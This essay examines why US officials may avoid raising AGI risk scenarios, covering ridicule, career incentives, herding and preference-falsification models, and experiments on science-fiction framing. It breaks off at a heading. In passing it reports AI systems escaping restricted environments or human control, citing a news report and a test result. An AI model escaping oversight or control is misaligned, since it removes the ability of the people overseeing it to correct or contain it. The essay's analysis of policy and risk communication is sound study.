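# Career risk, stigma and the "giggle factor": why officials hesitate to raise AGI scenarios

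## What the "giggle factor" is and what would show that it silences officials

The "giggle factor" is the tendency of an audience to laugh at a proposed threat before weighing the evidence for it. Specialists in asteroid impact have used the phrase to describe how people once received their subject. Some people now make a similar complaint about the reception of concerns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. They often add that some officials privately worry about AGI but keep quiet because they expect to suffer for speaking up. The claim is plausible, but silence leaves few records and has many possible causes.

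In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a career civil servant in a US cybersecurity office is drafting a briefing for a deputy secretary on the threats of the next few years. She has read the opening scenario of *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND. Mitre asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. She thinks something like this has a fair chance of happening, and she has to decide whether to give it a page.

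The deputy secretary may laugh. If he does, he will also take the pages on ransomware and pipelines less seriously, and the bad impression may last into her next meeting. Her supervisor may stop inviting her or write a less favourable appraisal, and the promotion may go to a colleague known for sound judgement. Someone may wonder whether she has been talking to a political party, or to an AI company that gains when its product sounds powerful. She could even lose access to sensitive work, or her job. She may drop the page even if none of this is likely, because nobody will ask why it is missing.

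### The terms

Writers define AGI differently, which affects how silly a warning about it sounds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defines it as AI that equals human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. TIME has used a stricter definition, AI that can learn and perform any cognitive task that a human can. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. More often, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* defines it in roughly this way and warns readers not to confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general.

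So the deputy secretary may read "AGI" and picture either a very capable remote worker or a "digital god", as one elected official put it in a remark that campaigners collected in If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* In 2024 four senators who led a bipartisan working group on AI asked the relevant committees to define AGI better and assess how likely it was, a request that *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes. An AGI scenario is a description of a future in which AGI or superintelligence changes the balance of power, escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. The term therefore covers scenarios as different as Mitre's million programmers and human extinction.

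Stigma is discredit that outlasts the laugh and spreads from a subject to the people who take it up. The analyst becomes "the AGI person," and colleagues discount what she writes about pipelines. Career risk is the chance that an official who raises a subject will lose a promotion, assignments, access or employment. Cover is a statement by someone of higher standing that lets an official raise the subject at less personal risk. Mitre's testimony gives the analyst a little cover because she can attribute the scenario to a Senate witness, but a speech by the secretary of her own department would give her much more.

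### Ridicule, disagreement and retaliation

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) discusses Helen Toner's 2024 testimony to Congress. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that people in policy circles often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy. The "pipe dream" reaction is close to the giggle factor. People who call such talk marketing are judging the speaker's motives, and that can hurt an official even when nobody finds the scenario funny.

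A good deal of resistance to AGI scenarios is neither of these. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the scenarios on offer were largely informal and that it was no longer clear which of them experts found most plausible. O'Shaughnessy, of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, argued against excitement about superintelligence in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). Other sceptics, reported in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), hold that doomsday talk draws attention from more immediate harms and could produce rules that favour the largest firms. These objections may be wrong, but they are claims about the world that an official can answer.

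The wide range of expert estimates is another reason for doubt. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance at 10–20%, calls such figures a wild guess. A deputy secretary who declines to plan around any one number because of that spread is not ridiculing the idea. Stigma has not silenced an analyst who leaves out the page on AGI because she expects him to have good counterarguments.

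Disagreement can be told from ridicule by whether the listener has considered what evidence would change his mind. Someone who disagrees can usually name some, whereas someone who laughs hasn't thought about it. Real audiences disagree and laugh at the same time. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a global-affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has a joke for a title but also engages with the military scenarios that AGI forecasters have published. An official who read it could find an argument to answer and also get a fair idea of how colleagues react to the subject.

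Retaliation requires someone with power over an official to use it to punish speech. It doesn't require ridicule, since a superior may punish a warning because he takes it seriously. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) drew on two former officials who described the informal reporting line to the White House from the federal centre that tests AI models. They stayed anonymous to avoid repercussions for current staff. The article is therefore decent evidence that people near the centre fear punishment for talking to reporters, but weak evidence about what happens to a colleague who raises AGI in an internal memo.

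The remedy depends on which of these problems an official faces. Political cover or familiarity with the subject may reduce ridicule, but neither helps much if a superior wants the subject dropped. An official who faces real disagreement needs better evidence.

### Who the officials are

"Officials" covers people with quite different careers, and the same statement about AGI can prevent one official's promotion and win votes for another. The descriptions below fit the United States, where most of the available evidence comes from.

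- **Career civil servants.** Supervisors appraise them, and the law has traditionally required a stated cause for dismissing them. Outright firing is therefore a smaller worry than slow damage: a dull assignment, a missed promotion, a name for poor judgement. The analyst belongs here.
- **Military officers.** Boards of more senior officers decide promotions, largely from written evaluations. Officers in the middle ranks whom successive boards pass over usually face separation or retirement, so a lukewarm report can end a career without anyone intending punishment.
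- **Political appointees.** They hold their posts at the pleasure of the president or of the person who appointed them. Their main exposure is to the charge of departing from the administration's line, whatever their peers find funny.
- **Legislators and their staff.** Voters judge legislators, and so do party leaders and donors. Staff depend on the member who employs them and can lose their jobs at once.

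Legislators may well have an incentive to speak. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who thinks politicians mostly follow voters and move very quickly once they see voter sentiment on an issue. Rep. Dave Min's office posted on his website an account of a roundtable at which he said he feared "a revolution on our hands" over AI's effects. A member who expected ridicule from his district would be unlikely to publicize that remark. These cases don't show that a civil servant or a colonel could say the same thing with as little risk.

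### The claim as a causal chain

For career costs to explain an official's silence, four things have to be true of that official:

1. She privately takes an AGI scenario seriously.
2. She expects a cost from saying so.
3. She stays silent because of that cost.
4. Without the cost, she would have spoken.

The last condition is needed because people often have several reasons for doing nothing, each sufficient on its own. The analyst may fear being laughed at and also have a two-page limit that would have kept the scenario out even without that fear.

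Consider a hypothetical group of 100 officials who never mention AGI. Suppose 40 of them take a scenario seriously, 20 of those 40 expect raising it to harm them, and 10 of those 20 would speak if that risk disappeared. Career risk then explains the silence of 10 of the 100, even though a survey would correctly find that half of those who take the scenario seriously are afraid to raise it. If six of the ten fear contradicting the president and four fear looking foolish, the giggle factor itself explains the silence of four.

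That last split matters here. Sanger and Volz reported in September 2026 that, according to former officials, some people in the administration saw a need to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross Trump. Michael Garcia, who had left a senior policy post at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in June, called it "a fear of getting ahead of the president". This is about as close as public testimony comes to showing the whole chain from private concern to an expected penalty to inaction. But the expected penalty was for disloyalty rather than for sounding foolish. Garcia also described technology executives who phoned the president and got policies changed or killed, which would give officials another reason to hold back, because speaking up might look pointless.

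Officials can also be partly silent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. The analyst could do something similar by keeping the million programmers in her briefing but cutting the term AGI. Anyone who only searched the briefing for that term would wrongly count her as silent.

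### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to stigma as an explanation for officials' silence is that they don't believe AGI scenarios, and so have no concerns to suppress. Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, thinks many people in Washington are unaware that AGI could arrive soon, or discount the possibility (*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, 2025). Doubt is a respectable position there. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) sets out the view that AI is overhyped alongside the view that superintelligence is a serious possibility.

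Disbelief is far from universal, though. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues confidentially surveyed 111 security practitioners, 87 percent of whom had served in the US government or still did. Of these respondents, 63 percent expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and the median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. However, more than 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and the work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The survey seems to show that some people close to the subject are privately concerned, but its percentages may not hold for officials at large.

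Stigma could also contribute to disbelief. If a subject is embarrassing, fewer officials read about it, and fewer come to believe in it. A survey limited to suppressed beliefs would miss this effect of the giggle factor, because it occurs before officials have formed a belief.

Another possible explanation for officials' silence is that nobody is responsible for the issue. Sanger and Volz point out that AI affects jobs, the military and much else, so no single congressional committee is well placed to lead on it. The practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed saw no institutional mechanism for acting on a warning sign that humans were losing control of AI. An official with nobody to send a warning to may reasonably not write one. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, by the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, adds that most people in politics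 seem to assume the technical community will solve the problem. That is an outsider's guess about other people's thinking, but such an assumption would also keep officials quiet.

More pressing work explains some of the remaining silence, since a staffer with a full week can skip AGI without being afraid to raise it. Lawmakers and aides told Sanger and Volz that, until September 2026, many members of Congress had noticed AI mainly because of public anger about data centres, a live issue in the midterm elections.

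Secrecy can also make officials look silent when they are not. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported in August on one such secret project. Officials working on it might discuss AGI scenarios every day without outsiders knowing. Any claim that officials are silent therefore has to specify the audience, because it is normal for a civil servant to say nothing to a reporter, but silence toward their own deputy secretary needs more explaining. Some of the reticence began outside government. Beall recalls that people in the AI field once considered it dangerous to raise AGI in Washington at all, because they feared speeding up what worried them.

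### What each kind of evidence can show

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, launched the practitioner survey because there was "limited empirical research" on how security officials perceive AGI, according to its *AI Risk Barometer* page. Much of the case that the giggle factor silences officials has to rest on indirect evidence, and each kind of evidence misses different things.

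| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why a career-minded official might sensibly hide a belief | How many officials are in that position |
| Experiments | Whether a likeness to science fiction by itself lowers trust in a warning | Whether people with jobs at stake react as the participants did |
| Self-report | What officials believe and fear, by their own account | Whether the fear caused the silence; people misread their own motives |
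| Promotion records | Whether officers who backed unpopular ideas rose more slowly | Whether the idea held them back, or something else about them |
| Studies of warnings | How organisations came to dismiss accurate warnings and believe false ones | Which warnings nobody dared to give |
| Case histories | How stigma around another subject formed, and how far it faded | Whether AGI resembles that subject closely enough |
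| Official documents | Which words and scenarios an office will put its name to | What the drafters cut, and why |
| Reported cases | That a particular official paid a price | How common such cases are |
| Comparisons before and after expert statements | Whether officials spoke more once they had cover | Whether the statement moved them, or the events behind it |

Most of these bear on whether officials have reason to expect a penalty for speaking. Evidence on whether they would otherwise have spoken is much scarcer, because it requires the penalty to change while the official's beliefs, authority and workload stay roughly the same. Experiments can create those conditions artificially. In real offices, the closest equivalent is a comparison before and after an expert statement, but prominent people tend to speak out just after something alarming has happened, and that event may also change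 officials' beliefs.

### Late 2026

AGI is no longer an unmentionable subject at the top of the US government. In September 2026 Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a blind race to build "a death machine", and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for colleagues on AI's dangers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the mood that week, and by 24 November *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) was calling AI's risks a problem of today. But Trump had said that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, and in October *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that the industry's leaders had become a political liability in Washington. It is unclear which versions of the subject are still risky to raise, and for whom. A civil servant probably risks little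 by writing a page on AI agents that break into other companies' computers. It could still be quite risky to write one that recommends slowing AI development or relies on an AI company's own estimate of the chance of extinction.

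## Theory: why a career-minded official may keep a belief private

Economists have built several models in which sensible people hide what they believe. The best-known describe investment managers, company employees and policy advisers, and none was written with AGI in mind. They are still useful here because saying an official "was worried about her career" can mean several things, and each model specifies who is judging her and for what.

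### The official's own sums

Take the analyst with a briefing to write for her deputy secretary, and suppose for now that she thinks only about her career. Let p be the chance that the AGI scenario is real, h the chance that people would then recognise she was right and credit her while she is still in post, and B the reward. Let s be the chance of ridicule and C its cost. She raises the scenario only if

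p × h × B > s × C

To illustrate with invented numbers, let p = 0.1, h = 0.2, B = 5, s = 0.5 and C = 1. The left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.5, so she drops the page.

She would stay silent even if some of these numbers changed fairly substantially. With everything else the same, she would still say nothing if she thought the scenario had a 49% chance of being real. Even certainty of getting the credit (h = 1) would only make her indifferent between speaking and staying silent. But cutting the chance of ridicule from 50% to below 10% would be enough by itself to make her speak. The best argument for caring about the giggle factor is that, on these numbers, a less scornful audience would change her behaviour more easily than better evidence would.

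The inequality doesn't include the size of the disaster, so she stays silent however large it is. But this assumes that she cares only about her career, and most officials presumably care about other things too. Suppose her page has a one in 1,000 chance of averting the disaster if the scenario is real, and averting it matters 10,000 times as much to her as avoiding ridicule. This adds 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 1 to the left side, which is enough for her to speak. Ridicule would therefore silence a public-spirited official who believes in a catastrophe only if she also thought that speaking would achieve almost nothing.

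### Being wrong alone

The inequality assumes that ridicule does harm but doesn't explain why. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) offered a reason why an unusual opinion might harm the person who voices it even when the audience is rational. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each is either "smart" and receives informative evidence, or "dumb" and receives noise, but neither knows which type they are. Employers see what the managers choose and how the investment turns out, then revise their opinion of each manager, which is all the managers care about.

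The important assumption is that smart managers tend to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes. If two managers disagree, then at least one of them is probably dumb. An illustration shows how much this matters. Let half of all managers be smart, let smart managers share a single piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time, and let dumb ones in effect toss a coin. If the market believes that both managers act on their own evidence, it will judge the second one as follows:

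| How the second manager did | Chance that he is smart |
|---|---|
| Right, along with the first | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, along with the first | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

A manager who is right alone is rated only slightly higher than one who is wrong in company, and one who is wrong alone is rated far lower. Suppose a second manager's evidence contradicts the first manager's choice. He should think the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail, and he can expect a rating of about 33% if he follows his own evidence and 56% if he copies. He therefore copies, and because he would have done so whatever his evidence showed, the market cannot infer that evidence from his choice.

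Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that such herding doesn't generally require smart people to make the same mistakes. In the simplest version of the model, someone whose reputation depends on predicting correctly will predict whichever outcome she thinks more likely. An analyst who puts the chance of an AGI catastrophe at 10%, and whose audience wants a yes or no, therefore does best to say no, even if she is the first person anyone has asked. Writing "about one in ten" would avoid the problem, but her superiors could learn very little from a single outcome about whether that was a good estimate.

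People may also copy others because they think the others know something, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call statistical herding. An analyst may notice that nobody in the intelligence agencies has raised AGI and infer that they looked into it and found little. If everyone reasons like this, a whole office can stay silent about AGI without anyone fearing for their career. In some versions of the statistical and career-based models, people behave identically, so an outsider could not tell by watching whether officials were silent out of fear or out of deference to others' judgment.

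Officials with good reason to trust their own judgement should herd less. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that people who know enough about their own ability may even contradict their predecessors too often. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a more recent paper with a model and some evidence from firms, predicts that people who already have high reputations herd less, partly because one bad outcome hurts them less. If that carries over to government, a celebrated scientist on an advisory board should find AGI easier to raise than a mid-career analyst would.

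### Agreeing with the boss

In these models, employers eventually learn who was right, but an official's supervisor may have to write her appraisal long before then. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied what happens when a firm has to rely on such subjective evaluations. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model in plain terms. A boss wants to estimate some number and has a rough guess, while an employee can work to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can check her work only against his own guess, so he rewards her for coming close to it. An employee who can tell what he thinks then has a reason to shade her report towards his guess.

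The model applies even when the boss sincerely wants good work and nobody is vain or intolerant, because he has no better way to judge the work than comparing it with his own view. AGI fits the model well, since a forecast about 2032 can't be checked in time for this year's appraisal. If the deputy secretary puts the chance of the million-programmer scenario at 1% and the analyst puts it at 20%, her estimate looks to him like poor work, and an estimate of 5% would look better.

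It is less clear how strong this pressure is in government. Prendergast found that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and the fairly flat pay of most civil servants may have a similar effect. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, although few civil servants have such a contract. Block (2001), in a comment on Prendergast in a free-market economics journal, argued that yes-men are mostly a problem of government, because firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. But markets can't show who is right about AGI either, so the difference between firms and government is probably smaller on this subject than he suggests.

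A subordinate may also keep quiet to protect the boss. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) describes employees who withhold compromising information to shield a superior from the consequences of knowing it. A written warning about AGI would put a deputy secretary on record as having received it, and he would look negligent if he did nothing and a disaster followed. An analyst might omit the warning to spare him that. This motive is nearly the opposite of the giggle factor, because the warning is dangerous to him only if someone may later take it seriously.

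### Looking captured

Capture is an outside interest's influence over an official, and perceived capture is the suspicion of that influence, whether or not it is justified. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) explains how such suspicion can silence an honest adviser. His own example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy, and who expects people to think she is racist if she says so.

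In the model, an adviser gets imperfect evidence about which of two situations holds and reports to a decision maker. A good adviser wants the same outcome as the decision maker, while a bad one always pushes one way, whatever the evidence. The decision maker doesn't know which kind he has. He acts on the report, later learns the truth, revises his opinion of the adviser, and then consults her again on a new question. The good adviser has no interest in promotion and cares about her reputation only because she wants him to believe her next time, much as the analyst wants her pages on ransomware and pipelines to carry weight.

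Suppose the deputy secretary sees a 20% chance that an adviser is captured, that a captured adviser always warns of a threat, and that an honest one reports her evidence, which is right three times in four. If she warns him and the threat doesn't materialise, his suspicion rises from 20% to 50% under Morris's formula. If she warns him and turns out to be right, it still rises to 25%, because a captured adviser was certain to warn him, while an honest one might have misread the evidence and missed the threat. If she reassures him, his suspicion falls to zero. So an honest adviser always has some reputational reason to reassure him. When she cares enough about future advice, he learns nothing from what she tells him.

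Morris's model fits AGI poorly in one important respect. In the model, advisers stop being candid when the present question matters little compared with later ones. An analyst who thinks AGI may kill everyone should consider it more important than pipelines, so the model predicts that she will speak. She might still hold back if she thinks this briefing won't affect any decision and wants to save her credibility for one that will. Plenty of officials may reason this way, but they would be waiting for a good moment to speak rather than being silenced.

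The result also depends on everyone knowing which way a captured adviser would lean. The deputy secretary may suspect that a warning about AGI is marketing, but he could equally suspect that dismissing AGI helps companies that want to avoid regulation. Morris finds that if the decision-maker worries about both, advisers can still report honestly when only two reports are possible, but will move toward middling reports when they can express more shades of opinion. The analyst might then write that "significant uncertainties remain".

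The problem largely disappears if the adviser can prove she saw the evidence. She should therefore find it easier to report a test in which an AI system broke out of its restricted environment than a personal forecast, even if the forecast is more important.

### Why numbers give cover

Morris took his idea from an essay by the economist Glenn Loury, who pointed out that punishing an opinion changes who is left expressing it. People who value their good standing stop, so listeners have more reason to think badly of those who continue. In a second illustration, also with invented numbers, 20 of an office's 100 officials are captured, and 90% of them talk up AGI, compared with 10% of the rest. That makes 18 captured speakers and 8 honest ones, so a colleague who assumes that a speaker is captured will be right 69% of the time (18/26).

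If half of the honest officials speak, there are still 18 captured speakers but now 40 honest ones, so the chance that a given speaker is captured falls to 18/58, or 0.31. Each honest speaker draws less suspicion because more honest officials are speaking, even though nobody's motives have changed and nobody has rebutted any accusation. This example doesn't show whether real accusations of capture are well founded.

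Moving from 8 honest speakers to 40 is difficult because one more honest official speaking up lowers the probability that a speaker is captured only from 0.69 to 0.67, and she bears nearly all of the suspicion herself. If honest officials will speak only when listeners would think them more likely honest than captured, at least 19 of them must speak together. An office where few officials speak and one where many do are both stable, and the officials in them may have identical beliefs.

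The economist Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification describes how an office might move from one state to the other. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines the term as choosing to express a preference that differs from one's private preference. Kuran's *Private and Public Preferences* (online 2008) gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His choice shows that he would rather riot than not, but it doesn't prove that he wants a new government. Likewise, an official's silence shows only that she prefers to stay silent.

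In Kuran's theory, people care about the outcome, their reputation and expressing what they really think. One person seldom decides the outcome, so the choice is mostly between reputation and self-expression, and people differ in how many others must speak before they will. In an office of five officials who need 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 colleagues to speak first, the first official speaks, the second follows, and soon all five have spoken. If the second official needs two colleagues instead of one, the first speaks alone and everybody dismisses that official as a crank. Because such a small difference in one person can matter so much, silence can end suddenly, and it is hard to predict when because nobody can observe how many others each person needs. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book, complained that it mostly takes the underlying motives for granted.

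The five officials may also be wrong about one another. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not. Telling each official the truth separately may not be enough to get them to speak up. If two officials will each raise AGI only with the other's support, and each reads the same survey of colleagues privately, neither knows that the other has read it. They need common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Sending the survey in an email that lists all its recipients, rather than by blind copy, creates something close to this.

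The political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), used this idea to explain public ceremonies, where each member of the audience can see that the others are watching too. By his reasoning, a cabinet secretary who mentions AGI at an all-staff meeting makes it safer for others to raise the subject than one who says the same thing to 50 people in private. Public letters from AI experts share some of these features, since everyone can see the text and who signed it.

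### Bad ideas and profitable alarm

These mechanisms would also silence people whose ideas are false. An analyst who raises a scenario with a 1% chance of happening faces the same ridicule as one who raises a scenario with a 10% chance, and has even less to gain. So even if officials are afraid to discuss AGI, their fear is not evidence that the AGI scenarios are right. Some of the silencing is useful. Morris notes that concern for reputation makes biased advisers tone down their advice and helps decision makers identify them, and that these benefits can outweigh the loss of honest advice. Staff reluctance also protects senior officials' time, since they would get little done if staff brought them every scenario they had read about.

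Preference falsification can also run in the other direction. Once worry about AGI becomes popular, officials who don't share it have a reason to pretend they do. A sudden rise in expressed concern might mean that people are saying what they always thought, that events have changed their minds, or that they are following a fashion. Kuran's theory is compatible with all three, which makes it easy to apply after the fact and hard to test.

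In some careers, officials can also benefit from raising an alarm. A frightening scenario can bring an office a larger budget, bring its author attention, and help her get a job at an AI company later. Suppose the analyst sees a 30% chance of a benefit like this, and values it at twice the harm of ridicule. That adds 0.6 to the left side of the original inequality, making it 0.7 against 0.5, so she writes the page. She would write it even if she thought the scenario had no chance of being real, because 0.6 alone is more than 0.5.

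Defiance may also help a person's reputation. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person may disobey an instruction in order to look able, since only someone with good information of her own would dare to. Chen and Ishida (2015) show in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* that unbiased experts will sometimes take the "politically incorrect" side to help their reputations, which reverses Morris's result under some conditions.

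The models therefore predict silence in some offices and exaggeration in others, depending on numbers that nobody has measured. An official in a unit that exists to study AI risk probably gains from raising AGI, so her superiors should discount her warnings slightly. An analyst who covers pipelines has no such incentive, so a warning from her would be more informative, but she is also less likely to give one.

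## Experiments: does resemblance to science fiction discredit a warning?

The models of career concern take the chance of ridicule as given. People usually attribute that ridicule to science fiction films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network turns on its makers and tries to exterminate humanity. An official who warns that an AI system might escape human control is describing something similar, so her listener remembers the film and concludes that she got the idea from it.

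That conclusion is partly reasonable. Screenwriters choose scenarios because they are exciting, not because they are likely, so a fear that came from a film would be very weak evidence about AI. But the resemblance doesn't show where her fear came from. She can answer the objection by pointing to a test result or an argument that would be just as good if nobody had made the film.

The opposite argument is that people struggle to plan for something they can't picture, and fiction gives them a picture. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but also leave them feeling that the subject belongs with superhero villains. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with raising public concern, and suggest it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had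 lived through the Second World War. If so, fiction helps most when the audience can connect it to something that has already happened, which is harder with AGI. Both arguments have precedents in other fields. Critics mocked a missile-defence programme as "Star Wars", while *WarGames* and the asteroid films of 1998 often get credit for making officials take a threat seriously.

A vivid scenario can also get more attention than it deserves. In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one humanities scholar said that books full of wonderful stories make AGI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean AGI poses the greatest risk.

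### Killer robots, God-like AI and the end times

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and attended campaign events to study what science fiction contributed. She cites a 2014 post by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", so at least some campaigners welcomed the comparison. Carpenter and Kevin Young recalled in Good Authority, a political-science site, that opponents accused the campaigners of using pop culture to scare the public. These critics worried that the films would make the warning too persuasive, which is nearly the reverse of the giggle factor.

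Critics in AI policy complain about religious language as well as references to robots. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's statement to a Senate forum, Omaar (2023) objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used for AGI in a widely read article. She considered it deliberately polarising, like the charge that geneticists are "playing God". Her main comparison was with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had encouraged the fear, and one paper predicted that such machines would be "black hole factories".

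The collider did no such thing, which shows that a warning can sound like a film and be false. It doesn't show that warnings about AGI are false, and Omaar didn't claim that it did. She told senators that experts disagree and policymakers can't know which of them are right, so policymakers should prepare. She proposed an institute that would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it and plan whom to notify if someone built it. She modeled the proposal on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which is an odd choice given her concern about how the subject sounds. But an official could follow her advice by raising AGI without talking about gods.

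Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech is harsher in his essay for Perry World House. He compares AGI forecasts to prophecies of the end times, with a machine messiah and a rapture for "nerds", and calls *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, speculative science fiction. He also thinks that forecasters extend exponential curves on dubious assumptions, that both AI firms and defence contractors profit from alarm, and that command in war requires judgement about goals and values, which machines can't supply. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. These points are easier to answer than the rapture joke, which colleagues may well remember longer.

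The comparison with religion had reached the general press by 2023, when the Washington Post quoted critics as saying that claims of extinction risk "sound closer to a religion than research". *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking that risk seriously, replies to these and other critics from that year.

### The "killer robots" label

Everyone in this debate assumes that associations with science fiction matter to audiences. Young and Carpenter tested this in a survey experiment published in 2018. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they gave their views on the weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed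 people's attitudes.

They reported in Good Authority that neither the label nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. A small effect is still possible, because with 500 people in each group, a simple comparison of yes-or-no answers would miss a real difference of five percentage points more than half the time.

They did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and that their opposition was stronger still if they had answered the film questions first. Nobody assigned them to watch the films, so perhaps people who distrust machines enjoy films about dangerous ones. Even so, reminding the keenest viewers about the films seems to have made them more worried, which fits poorly with the view that science fiction makes people laugh off a threat.

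Earlier survey evidence had pointed the same way. Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that support for a campaign against autonomous weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots", although the term did seem to affect media coverage. Opinion on the weapons could still change. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a reply on the same blog by a researcher with a competing study, argued that public support for them rises when people hear that they are more necessary. People therefore seem to have responded to reasons more than to the label. The campaigners may have gained publicity from the name without losing much credibility with the public, though diplomats and generals could have reacted differently.

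### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) covers a subject closer to AGI. It reports three preregistered online experiments, run in 2024 on 10,800 members of the public, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

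The headlines about extinction made people take extinction slightly more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. If resemblance to science fiction made most people reject a warning, these ratings should have stayed flat or fallen.

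Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics often claim, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. An official who fears that colleagues will accuse her of distracting from fraud or bias can cite this result, although it concerns the public's attention and not a department's budget.

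The design is a limited test of the giggle factor. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, which may have made the extinction stories sound more respectable than the same claims would from a mid-level analyst. No group read the same warning with the science-fiction elements removed. Ridicule could be part of the reason participants rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, but so could ordinary doubt. Even researchers readily associate these warnings with science fiction. When Hoes announced the results online, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom", and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* criticised the phrase while accepting her findings.

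People may react differently to a longer argument than to headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk, conversation and audience discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

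These people had chosen to attend, and 93% of them already thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority. There was no control group, and some attendees may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. Still, the result suggests that newcomers can spend an hour or two on the most extreme AGI scenario without dismissing it. A sceptical deputy secretary, who wouldn't spend that long on it, might react differently.

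### Low priority is not the same as ridicule

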